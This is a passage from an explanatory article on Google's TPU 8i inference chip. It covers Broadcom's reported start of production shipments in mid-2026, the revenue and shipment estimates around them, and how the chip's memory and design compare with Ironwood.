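# Google's TPU 8i and the start of its shipments by Broadcom in 2026

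## What a TPU is and how Google and Broadcom divide the work

TPU 8i is a chip for running AI models. Google designed it, and the American semiconductor company Broadcom turns the design into a product that a factory can make, then supplies the finished chips. On 2 September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that production shipments had begun in the quarter from May to July. Broadcom also delivered the previous chip, Ironwood, in high volume that quarter. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* gives Tan's words in full. Broadcom refers to the TPU 8i as "TPU v8i".

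### A grid of multipliers

TPU stands for tensor processing unit. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a neural network consists largely of tensors whose entries are its weights. Running the network means multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products, billions of times. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, describes TPUs as custom chips for this matrix arithmetic.

The first TPU did the work in a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, 65,536 in all. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how it operates. The chip first loads a block of weights into the grid, one per cell. Input numbers then enter at the left edge and move across one cell at a time. Each cell multiplies the passing number by its weight and adds the product to a running sum, which moves on to the next cell. This arrangement, called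 a systolic array, saves energy because reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes far more power than multiplying it, and each number read is used in a whole row of multiplications.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the more general chip that Nvidia sells for AI. GPUs and ordinary processors use much of their circuitry for caches, multithreading and other features that raise average speed across many kinds of program. Google's engineers left most of these out of the first TPU, where control logic took up 2% of the chip. This made room for multipliers and memory. It also made the chip's timing more predictable, which mattered for services where a person was waiting for the answer.

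The contrast has since narrowed. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) note in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that most competing AI chips now contain systolic arrays too. But Google's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, still decides in advance what to store in which memory, while some other chips rely on caches. According to these Google engineers, the TPU has not gone out of date as AI methods changed, despite sceptics' warnings that so specialised a chip would. Its basic layout from 2017 survives in Ironwood, although the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was not yet part of Google's workload then and makes up 74% of it now.

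Google had discussed using special chips since 2006 but had always concluded that the spare capacity in its data centres could do the work for free. That changed in 2013, when it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would force it to double its data centres. Google set a target of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs and had its own chip in use 15 months after the project began. In 2017 tests, the TPU ran Google's applications 15 to 30 times faster, on average, than an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU of the same period. Those ratios are for 2015 hardware, so they don't show how a TPU compares with Nvidia's chips today.

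### The generations

The first TPU was a card that slotted into an existing server. From the second generation on, Google connected TPUs through a fast, dedicated network into pods, groups of chips that work as one machine. Google Cloud customers can rent part of a pod, called a slice.

| Generation | Year | Main purpose | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | Inference | Google's first AI chip |
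| TPU v2 | 2017 | Training | Pods, of up to 256 chips; high-bandwidth memory |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | Training | Liquid cooling; pods of 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | Training | Optical switches between racks; pods of 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | Training | Pods of 8,960; a cheaper sister chip, v5e |
| Trillium (v6) | 2024 | Mainly inference | 4.7 times the peak computing speed of v5e |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | Both | 8-bit floating-point arithmetic; pods of 9,216 |
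| TPU 8t | Announced April 2026 | Training | Pods of 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | Announced April 2026 | Inference | More on-chip memory; a new pod network |

Training builds a model by working through large amounts of data and adjusting the model's weights. Inference uses the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce answers. The labels in the table describe emphasis only. Google's engineers count Ironwood among their training machines, while Tan describes it as optimised for inference, and Google Cloud offers it for both. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, treats Ironwood as the point where the TPU line turned towards inference. The eighth generation made the split explicit. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, announced its two chips together, but notes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that either chip can run either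 kind of work.

### Why memory speed limits text generation

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it answers a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip can use each weight it fetches on many tokens, so its multipliers stay busy and arithmetic limits the speed. In the second, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the one before. The chip must fetch the weights from memory again for every token, and it performs only about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each byte it reads, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026).

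At its peak rates, Ironwood reads roughly 7.3 terabytes from memory and performs 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a single chip serves one user with a model of 100 billion one-byte weights, reading the weights once takes about 14 milliseconds, while the 200 billion operations for one token take about 0.04 milliseconds. The multipliers would be idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their number would not make the answer faster.

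Operators reduce the problem by batching, which means serving many users together so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. In the example, reading and arithmetic would take equally long at a little over 300 simultaneous users. The KV cache limits how much batching helps. It stores intermediate results so that the model can add a token without reprocessing the whole text. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows with the combined length of prompt and answer, and the chip must read it for each new token. Long documents and long reasoning before an answer therefore add memory traffic that batching does not reduce.

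A TPU has both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and SRAM. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor and holds the model's weights. SRAM is on the processor itself and is much faster, but there is much less of it. TPU v5p, for example, had 96 gigabytes of HBM and 128 megabytes of SRAM. According to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to keep everything in SRAM, but language models outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory.

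The design of recent models raises the demand further. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its "experts"; DeepSeek-V3 has 256. This reduces computation, but the machine must still hold all the experts in memory, usually spread over several chips. The chips then exchange frequent small messages, and the delay on each message matters more than how much data the network can carry. The layout of the pod therefore affects how quickly a user gets an answer.

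The memory rule has exceptions. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of small language models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, serving one user at a time on four Nvidia GPUs. The slowest GPU, the L4, reached about 81% of its peak memory speed, while the fastest, the H100, reached only 27%. Faster memory therefore helped much less than the simple calculation predicts. These percentages do not apply directly to large commercial services, which run bigger models and batch requests from many users, but they are a good reason to treat any chip's stated memory speed as an upper limit.

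Chipmakers have nonetheless increased arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, calculate that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. In January 2026, they wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference, and that earlier inference versions were scaled-down training chips. Google announced TPU 8i three months later.

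### From Google's design to the data centre

Google decides the architecture, including how many multipliers and how much memory a chip has and how the chips connect. For the eighth generation, its hardware engineers worked with Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that designing, manufacturing and deploying such a chip takes two to three years, so the architects have to guess what AI models will look like by then.

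A design partner then converts the architecture into circuits that a factory can produce. Broadcom has done this for Google since the TPU programme began, according to the industry analyst Jon Peddie in *Ironwood chetyorka*. For TPU 8t, the partner is the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Broadcom calls an AI chip that it develops with and for one customer an XPU. Its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to the American securities regulator, describes its side of the work as a platform that combines customers' chip designs with memory, data links and packaging. Tan gave a similar list on the September call, transcribed in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*: the circuits that send data at high speed in and out of the chip (SerDes), the links between chips, the integration of HBM and SRAM, and advanced packaging. He added that Broadcom takes TPUs from definition to production faster than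 anyone else and without having to send a corrected design to the factory. Broadcom has an interest in telling investors this, but avoiding corrections is a real skill, since a corrected design means another round of manufacture.

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the silicon. Broadcom makes some radio filters and lasers in its own factories but outsources most of its other production. Memory makers supply the HBM, and a packaging plant mounts the HBM stacks and the processor close together on a shared base. Contractors also assemble and test the chips. A delay at any of these steps can hold up the rest, and StatementDog's summary of the call lists advanced wafers, substrates (the base layers of the package) and HBM as possible bottlenecks. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said that the growing memory content of XPUs was lowering the company's gross margin,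 which suggests that Broadcom pays for the HBM and recovers the cost in the price of the chip.

Broadcom keeps most of its stock in a warehouse in Malaysia. For most of its products, title and control pass to the customer in Penang, before the goods travel on, according to the extract from its accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. It is unclear from the accounts whether TPUs follow this route. Going by the practice up to Ironwood, technicians at the data centre install the chips four to a board and 64 to a rack, together with ordinary processors and liquid cooling, and connect the racks into a pod. Since TPU v4, a rack can start work once its own chips and cables are in place, whereas previously one late component could keep a whole pod idle.

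Broadcom earns money from Google at several of these stages. It sells Google chips and networking equipment, and it books chip revenue when control passes to the customer, whether or not the chips are running yet. It also charges for development. For most development contracts, it books the fee gradually, in proportion to the costs incurred, so it can record some revenue from a new chip well before the first delivery. In April 2026, Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026) announced one agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs and another to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks. The second agreement runs up to 2031.

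### Quarters and kinds of shipment

Broadcom's financial year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 therefore began on 3 November 2025. Its third quarter, when TPU 8i shipments started, ran from 4 May to 2 August 2026, according to Broadcom's (2026) results. The fourth ran from 3 August to 1 November, so the "Q4" Tan spoke of on 2 September had begun a month earlier.

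A customer first receives samples of a new chip, which engineers use to look for faults and prepare software. Production shipments, which are deliveries of finished chips for actual use, can come months later. Broadcom had "delivered silicon" for OpenAI's first chip by June 2026 but still expected production late in the year, according to VectorShift's record of that month's investor call. The term "production shipments" doesn't specify a quantity, so a first delivery could be a few hundred chips or many thousands. "High volume" does refer to quantity, but Tan gave no number. He used the term for Ironwood in the third quarter and expected high-volume shipments of TPU 8i to build up in the fourth.

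Google decides when the chip reaches general availability, the point at which any cloud customer can rent it, on a timetable separate from shipments. Vahdat promised general availability for both eighth-generation chips before the end of 2026. Google Cloud's product page lists Ironwood as generally available and TPU 8i as "Coming soon".

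## What Broadcom reported for May to July 2026

In his prepared remarks on 2 September, according to StatementDog's transcript, Tan said that Broadcom had delivered Ironwood in high volume to both Google and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. "At the same time," he said, "we began production shipments" of TPU 8i for Google. He mentioned high volume for TPU 8i only in his forecast for August to October, saying that Broadcom expected to "ramp up high volume shipments of the TPU version 8i to Google".

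CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), a trade magazine's report on the call, makes the same distinction between the two stages, so the transcript is not the only source for it.

Google was the only recipient of TPU 8i that Tan named for either quarter. He gave no date for the first delivery, so it may have come at any time between 4 May and 2 August. He said Broadcom was "now shipping" the chip ahead of MediaTek's TPU 8t, which suggests that deliveries were continuing in early September. He also said TPU 8i's performance was at least comparable with that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

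### "Production" and "volume"

Tan's word "production" rules out test samples but gives no quantity, so a headline announcing "volume shipments" of TPU 8i for May to July would go further than he did. He had used "high volume" for Ironwood one sentence earlier, but he used it for TPU 8i only when describing the following quarter. He was talking to investors, who like to hear the phrase, so he had every reason to use it for May to July if TPU 8i had already been shipping in large numbers.

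Constellation Research gave a looser summary, reporting Tan as saying that shipments of Google's TPU, of Ironwood for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta "are all ramping". This fairly describes his outlook but doesn't specify which of these chips Broadcom was already delivering in quantity by the end of July.

Ironwood's history shows how long the gap between first production and high volume can be. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation estimates chip sales, dates the start of Ironwood's production to the second half of 2025. Ironwood made up a minority of TPU output at first, and its large-scale increase came only in 2026. Epoch AI also believes that TPU production usually moves to a new chip faster than Nvidia's or AMD's does, because there tends to be little overlap between one TPU and the next. Tan forecast high volume one quarter after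 the first production shipments, which would be faster than Ironwood's increase but not implausible.

He said production shipments of TPU 8i had already started, but he was only forecasting that they would increase to high volume. Broadcom's head of investor relations had opened the call by referring listeners to the risks that could make the company's forecasts wrong.

Broadcom's press release of 2 September does not mention TPU 8i, Ironwood or Google. Tan's statement in it refers to "custom AI accelerators and networking" in general. The disclosure therefore consists of a few spoken sentences, which give no unit count or revenue for TPU 8i. Broadcom does not seem to have given either figure in response to analysts' questions. StatementDog's summary of that part of the call covers limits on supply, a substrate plant in Singapore, network switches, data-centre sites and profit margins.

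### What the revenue figures can show

Broadcom reported $16.7 billion in AI chip revenue for the quarter, 221% more than a year earlier and 54% more than in the previous quarter. This total includes networking chips as well as XPUs. Tan said XPUs made up 73% of it, which works out to about $12.2 billion and leaves about $4.5 billion for networking.

He also said that XPU "shipments" had risen more than 3.5 times in a year. This appears to refer to revenue, although the word suggests a count of chips and StatementDog's Chinese summary treats it as one. AI revenue rose 221% to $16.7 billion, which implies about $5.2 billion a year earlier, and according to Epoch AI, Broadcom put the XPU share at 65% in that earlier quarter. XPU revenue therefore grew 3.6 times, from about $3.4 billion to $12.2 billion. The number of chips may have grown by more or less than that, depending on how the average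 price changed.

The $12.2 billion is an upper limit on Broadcom's TPU revenue, because XPUs include chips for companies other than Google. Broadcom also shipped OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, in the quarter. Tan counted six XPU customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he had announced the fifth on the December 2025 call, up from three customers three months earlier. Some of the $12.2 billion may also be fees for developing chips that Broadcom has yet to deliver.

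Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that nearly all the remaining XPU revenue, about $7 to $7.5 billion, came from Google. Estimates for 2025 put Google's share at about 90%. HSBC forecast a 78% share for 2026, which would be $9.5 billion of the quarter's $12.2 billion. That forecast covers Google as a customer, but Broadcom now also delivers TPUs for Anthropic, so TPUs' share of the revenue could be higher than Google's.

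TPU revenue includes both Ironwood and TPU 8i, but Broadcom did not give the proportions. Tan's wording suggests that most of it came from Ironwood. Broadcom held $4.5 billion of inventory on 2 August, about twice the $2.3 billion it held nine months earlier, and Thuener attributed the increase to strong demand for semiconductors. The increase is weak evidence that Broadcom was preparing to deliver more TPU 8i chips, since it could also reflect growing sales of Ironwood.

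Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for August to October, which Tan called an acceleration in the press release. That is true of year-over-year growth, which would rise from 221% to 236%. But growth from the previous quarter would slow from 54% to 30%, and the amount added would fall from $5.9 billion to $5.0 billion.

The extra $5 billion cannot all come from TPU 8i either. Tan said Broadcom expected four things in the quarter: faster shipments of Ironwood to Anthropic, the increase in TPU 8i for Google, continuing shipments of Jalapeño, and production shipments of Meta's own accelerator, MTIA. Networking revenue would also grow. If XPUs kept their 73% share, they would account for about $3.7 billion of the increase, divided among four chips.

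### Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips

Neither company publishes a count of TPUs shipped, so outsiders have to estimate it from the revenue. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. This unit, used to compare different chips, is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia GPU that dominated AI data centres in 2023 and 2024. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips because the mix shifted towards more powerful ones.

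Epoch AI's general method starts from the figures Broadcom gives investors. Epoch AI takes the quarter's AI revenue, keeps the part from XPUs, estimates how much of that is for TPUs, and divides the result by an estimated average price per chip.

The price is harder to estimate. For each generation of TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, the HBM, the packaging that joins them, and parts such as the power supply and circuit board. For Ironwood, the total is between $4,600 and $5,500. Epoch AI then adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price as gross profit, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible and estimates Ironwood's price at between $9,800 and $14,700, with a median of about $12,000.

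The method also requires the mix of TPU generations in each quarter, because their prices differ widely. By these estimates, an Ironwood costs Google nearly three times as much as a Trillium, the previous generation. Epoch AI takes the mix from industry reports and conversations with experts. It then runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its plausible range, to get a median and a 90% confidence interval.

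The published method predates the third-quarter estimate. Its price table still ended with Ironwood in July 2026, so any TPU 8i price used in the estimate must have been added later, with little public evidence behind it.

#### Which quarters it compares

"Third quarter" could mean Broadcom's fiscal quarter, from May to July, or the calendar quarter, from July to September. For TPU 8i, the difference matters because only the calendar quarter includes August and September, when Broadcom expected high-volume shipments to build up. Epoch AI first models fiscal quarters, then converts the results to calendar quarters for its published tables by interpolation, dividing each fiscal quarter's chips among the calendar months it covers.

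Broadcom's revenue makes the fiscal reading more likely. Value the Markets' *Broadcom (NASDAQ: AVGO) Posts Record AI Revenue, Shares Fall* puts AI revenue in the second fiscal quarter at $10.8 billion. If XPUs made up 65% to 70% of that, the range Epoch AI reports from earlier calls, they brought in $7.0 to $7.6 billion. The rise to $12.2 billion is then between 61% and 74%, which is consistent with 65% more TPUs.

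If the estimate covers a calendar quarter, Broadcom's AI revenue grew only about 38% over the same period, based on the same interpolation and Broadcom's forecast for August and September. TPUs would then have had to grow far faster than the rest of Broadcom's AI business, just when OpenAI's chip was arriving. So the estimate probably covers May to July, the same quarter as Tan's remarks.

#### How much of it is TPU 8i

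The headline figures combine all types of TPU. They do allow a rough test of whether TPU 8i made up much of the total.

Two million H100-equivalents across 800,000 chips is an average of 2.5 per chip, up from 2.1 in the previous quarter, when about 485,000 chips provided 1 million. Epoch AI's conversion seems to follow rated arithmetic speed, since it counts 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which each have about 66% of the H100's rated speed, as one H100. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Google rates Ironwood at about 4,600 trillion, so by that measure an Ironwood counts as roughly 2.3 H100s.

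The chip and H100-equivalent figures are rounded too coarsely to show whether TPU 8i's share was substantial or close to zero. They give an average of 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, slightly more than Ironwoods alone could provide. But if the true figures were 840,000 chips and 1.95 million H100-equivalents, the average would be 2.3, the same as in a quarter with only Ironwoods. The rise from 2.1 could also have happened without TPU 8i, if Ironwood replaced the last of the much slower Trilliums.

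Epoch AI's rules of thumb about production do not settle the matter. It assumes that a new generation quickly displaces the old one within each class of chip, but that inference and training chips can be produced side by side. It classes Ironwood as a training chip, so TPU 8i would supplement Ironwood rather than replace it. Tan's forecast is consistent with that at least for the following quarter, when he expected deliveries of both to increase.

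### Checking the estimate against Broadcom's revenue

Dividing the $12.2 billion of XPU revenue by 800,000 chips gives about $15,000 per chip. If the count is right, the average TPU cost at most this much, because some of the revenue came from chips for other companies. Epoch AI's price range for Ironwood lies entirely below this limit, so it is consistent with the count and the revenue.

The table shows how much of Broadcom's XPU revenue would have to come from TPUs, at various average prices, for a count of 800,000 TPUs to be correct. Epoch AI collected the $8,000, $12,000 and $13,000 figures for Ironwood from outside sources, and $12,000 is also its own median.

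| Average price per TPU | Where the price comes from | TPU revenue for 800,000 chips | Share of XPU revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | A semiconductor research firm | $6.4 billion | 52% |
| $9,800 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | $7.8 billion | 64% |
| $12,000 | Epoch AI's median; The Information | $9.6 billion | 79% |
| $13,000 | An analyst | $10.4 billion | 85% |
| $14,700 | High end of Epoch AI's range | $11.8 billion | 96% |

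The $12,000 row is very close to HSBC's forecast of 78% for Google, but this doesn't show that the price is right. Epoch AI calculates the number of chips by dividing Broadcom's revenue by a price, so multiplying that number by the same price will always give a believable share of the revenue. The comparison would reveal an arithmetic mistake or a badly wrong allocation between customers. The price has a large effect on the estimate. If TPU revenue was $9.6 billion but the average chip sold for $8,000, Broadcom shipped 1.2 million TPUs, 50% more than the estimate. At $14,700, it shipped about 650,000.

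Memory, an expensive part of the chip, makes the price less certain. According to CRN, Tan said that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers, although memory shortages can delay their use of its products. If he meant HBM, Epoch AI's price would include a component that Broadcom does not sell, and the same revenue would cover more chips. He more likely meant the ordinary memory in the servers around the chips, since Thuener's comment on margins suggests that Broadcom pays for the HBM.

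The estimate of 800,000 chips is more reliable than the estimate of 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the organisation changed its assumptions about how quickly Google moves from one TPU to the next, and trimmed its estimate of Broadcom's margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their combined computing power rose by 36%. By Epoch AI's prices, a Trillium costs about one and a half times as much as a v5e and has 4.7 times the peak speed, so the same money spent on Trillium instead of v5e buys somewhat fewer chips but far more computing power. The mix of chips is hardest to judge in periods like the third quarter of 2026, when a new chip was just entering production.

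Epoch AI's estimates for other companies suggest how large its errors might be. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's revenue model gave 2.54 million, about 15% too few. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million chips, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. That estimate was based on the size of data centres rather than revenue, so the Nvidia comparison is the better guide to the TPU figure. However, Nvidia reveals more about its sales than Google and Broadcom do about TPUs, and nobody has yet been able to compare Epoch AI's TPU count with an official one.

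Even an exact count of shipments would not equal the number of TPUs in use. Epoch AI lists the delay between production and use among the limitations of its method. Tan also told analysts that Broadcom could ship "significantly more", but that he had to ask whether customers would use the chips in time, given how long data-centre buildings take to complete.

### What investors expected in June, and the fourth quarter

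The previous call, in June 2026, had prepared listeners for most of this. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan describes an agreement made in April to give Anthropic five more gigawatts of computing based on "next-generation" TPUs, beginning in 2027. The production shipments reported in September were for Google, so they don't conflict with that date. Google had announced TPU 8i in April and promised to rent it out before the end of the year. It needed production chips by about the summer or early autumn to do that, so the shipments appear to be on schedule.

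In June, Broadcom still expected production of OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, late in 2026. By September, Tan was listing it among the products shipped between May and July. He used the term "production shipments" for TPU 8i but not for Jalapeño, so the Jalapeño shipments may have been small. Even so, the quarter's rise in XPU revenue may not have come from TPUs alone.

Broadcom reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the whole company, close to its forecast of about $29.4 billion. It also raised its forecast of AI revenue for fiscal 2026 from $56 billion to $58 billion. Two thirds of the $58 billion falls in the second half of the year. Some analysts on the September call thought the longer-term outlook was cautious, according to CRN, and the shares fell about 1% after the market closed.

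Broadcom's fourth quarter ended on 1 November 2026. A year earlier, it reported fourth-quarter results on 11 December, 39 days after the quarter ended, and the same interval would put this year's results at about 10 December. Until then, the high-volume shipments of TPU 8i remain a forecast. Revenue of $21.7 billion or more would not confirm them, since extra Ironwoods for Anthropic or a faster start for Meta's chip could produce the same total. Tan or Google would have to confirm them in a statement about TPU 8i itself.

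## How TPU 8i works and how it differs from Ironwood

Google compares TPU 8i with Ironwood. An Ironwood package contains two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that calculate, with eight stacks of HBM beside them. Each die has one TensorCore, which contains the multiplier grids, and two SparseCores, smaller processors for moving scattered data. Google Cloud's technical documentation for the chip, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, lists 192 gigabytes of HBM per package, read at up to 7,380 gigabytes per second. The package's peak speed is 4,614 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers. A full pod has 9,216 chips.

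TPU 8i also has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, plus a separate input/output die, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Most of the TPU 8i figures below come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, by Google employees Gupta and Mugazambi (2026). A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second, and a terabit is an eighth of a terabyte.

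| | Ironwood | TPU 8i | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 288 GB | 1.5 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,380 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | 1.17 times |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB | 3 times |
| Peak arithmetic | 4.6 petaFLOPS (8-bit) | 10.1 petaFLOPS (4-bit) | Different formats |
| Bandwidth between chips | 9.6 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | 2 times |
| Hardware for combining results | Four SparseCores | One Collectives Acceleration Engine | |
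| Network layout | 3D torus | Boardfly | |
| Largest pod | 9,216 chips | 1,152 chips, 1,024 active | One eighth |
| TPUs per host processor | 4 | 2 | |

The units in the capacity row are slightly uncertain. Google Cloud lists Ironwood's memory in binary gigabytes in one place and in ordinary gigabytes, which are 7% smaller, in another. For TPU 8i, Google uses only ordinary gigabytes. The increase is probably a true 50%, because it fits a change from eight layers of memory per stack to twelve. Ironwood's eight-layer stacks hold 24 gigabytes each, and TPU 8i's hold 36, which is what twelve such layers would hold. A taller stack holds more data but has no more connections to the processor, which would explain why bandwidth rose much less than capacity.

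### Two peak speeds in two formats

A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Halving the bits makes the number less precise, but it reduces the data the chip has to move and often doubles the operations per second on hardware built for the shorter format. Google's specification table lists TPU 8i at 10.1 petaFLOPS for 4-bit numbers. Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic, so its 4.6 petaFLOPS is an 8-bit figure and the two aren't directly comparable. If TPU 8i runs 8-bit work at half its 4-bit speed, it reaches about 5 petaFLOPS, 9% more than Ironwood.

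Some evidence suggests that TPU 8i does better than that. heise online gives a pod of 1,152 chips a peak of 11.6 exaFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, or 10.1 petaFLOPS per chip, which is the same figure that Google labels as 4-bit. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*, an analyst's review of the announcement, also infers about 10 petaFLOPS per chip from Google's 8-bit rating for the pod. Both labels could be right if TPU 8i runs the two formats at the same speed, or one could be a mistake. Gupta and Mugazambi describe built-in 4-bit arithmetic only in their account of TPU 8t, the training chip, although other reports say TPU 8i has it too. xpu.pub criticized Google in April for not giving speeds for each format, and the published specifications still don't settle the question.

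The answer matters mainly for prefill, where arithmetic sets the pace, and much less for decode.

### How far faster memory goes

If a TPU 8i holds 100 gigabytes of weights, reading them once at 8,601 gigabytes per second takes about 11.6 milliseconds, so the chip can complete at most 86 steps per second. Each step produces one token for every user in the batch. An Ironwood needs 13.6 milliseconds for the same read and can complete at most 74 steps per second, so the TPU 8i is only 17% faster by this measure.

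The 100 gigabytes is a realistic load for one chip. Qwen3.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, has 397 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 397 gigabytes, or about 99 gigabytes per chip when split across four chips. With a single user, the chips would read only the experts used for the current token, but a large batch uses nearly all of them.

The larger capacity lets a TPU 8i hold about twice as many conversations as an Ironwood. After storing 100 gigabytes of weights, it has 188 gigabytes left for KV caches, while an Ironwood has 92. Each step takes longer as the caches fill, because the chip has to read them as well as the weights. With the memory full, a step would take about 33 milliseconds on TPU 8i and 26 on Ironwood. Total output per chip would be 50% to 60% higher on TPU 8i, depending on how one interprets Ironwood's capacity, but each user would receive about 30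 tokens per second instead of 38.

Large batches therefore make TPU 8i cheaper to run but don't give users faster answers. An operator who wants faster answers has to spread the model over more chips, so that each has less to read. If 64 chips share Qwen3.5, each holds about 6.2 gigabytes and reads it in 0.7 milliseconds. If memory were the only limit, the chips could run nearly 1,400 steps per second. In practice they would run far fewer, because they have to exchange results many times in every step, and those exchanges don't get shorter when more chips share the weights. Most of the new features in TPU 8i address these delays.

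### What fits in 384 megabytes

Google has been slow to add SRAM to its chips. Jouppi and colleagues explain that SRAM has shrunk more slowly than other circuits, so it takes up a growing share of the chip. The amount on Google's training chips grew from 32 megabytes in 2017 to 128 in 2023. Ironwood also has 128 megabytes, and TPU 8i, in the next generation, has three times as much.

Vahdat says this keeps "a model's active working set entirely on-chip", and that Google chose the size to suit the KV caches of reasoning models in large-scale use. Gupta and Mugazambi make the weaker claim that the chip can hold "a larger KV Cache" in SRAM. A post on X from inside Google, reproduced by traeai, says only that the chip doesn't have to fetch weights or cached data from HBM "as often".

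The active working set can't mean all of a model's weights. In the example above, the 384 megabytes of SRAM on each chip could hold 0.4% of the chip's 100 gigabytes of data, and not having to fetch that part from HBM would save 0.045 milliseconds of an 11.6-millisecond step. The 1,024 active chips in a pod have 393 gigabytes of SRAM between them, just short of the 397 that Qwen3.5 needs at one byte per weight. At half a byte per weight, the model would fit but would take up half the pod's SRAM.

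The KV cache is a better candidate for the chip's 384 megabytes of SRAM. For each token, a typical model stores lists of numbers called keys and values in every layer. A model with 60 layers might store eight keys and eight values per layer, each 128 numbers long, at one byte per number. One token would then need 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 = 122,880 bytes, so the SRAM could hold 3,125 tokens, or a few pages of text. If a chip served 64 conversations of 10,000 tokens each, their caches would take 79 gigabytes, about 200 times its SRAM.

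Some newer models need much less. Qwen3.5 has two sets of keys and values per layer instead of eight, and only some of its layers keep a cache that grows with the text, so the same space would hold several times as many tokens. An operator can also divide the caches among many chips. On the assumptions above, the SRAM of all 1,024 active chips would hold 320 conversations of 10,000 tokens, or about one for every three chips. That might suit an expensive service for customers who need very fast answers, but few operators could afford to serve the general public that way.

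Holding the cache in SRAM helps most when the model is split across many chips. With Qwen3.5 on 256 chips, each chip would read its 1.6 gigabytes of weights in 0.18 milliseconds. Reading another 384 megabytes of cache from HBM would add a quarter to that time. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* puts SRAM bandwidth at roughly ten times that of HBM, so reading the cache from SRAM would avoid most of the extra time.

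Google's software suggests that KV caches are often too large to fit in the chip's memory. InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs* (2026) describes a library, released in November, that moves blocks of KV cache between HBM, host memory, shared storage and the data-centre network. This library would be unnecessary if SRAM could hold the caches of ordinary services.

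In one sense, Vahdat's statement is true of both TPU 8i and Ironwood. Their multipliers take their inputs from SRAM, so the data they are using at any moment is always on the chip.

The extra SRAM also lets TPU 8i fetch data further ahead, a benefit that Google's announcements barely mention. While a TPU works on one block of data, it fetches the next from HBM, and both blocks have to fit in SRAM. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, a SemiAnalysis study by Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), reports that one setting on Ironwood made the blocks so large that they left almost no room to fetch ahead. Smaller working blocks raised the speed of text generation by 49%, from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens per second. The test used a very small model, and careful tuning had already solved the problem on Ironwood, so TPU 8i won't gain another 49% from its extra SRAM, but it should need less tuning.

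### Combining results across chips

When several chips share one layer of a model, each multiplies its inputs by its own part of the weights and gets only a partial result. The chips then have to add up these results and distribute the total before they can start the next layer. Engineers call this kind of joint operation a collective. A model divided this way needs collectives in every layer, for every token it generates.

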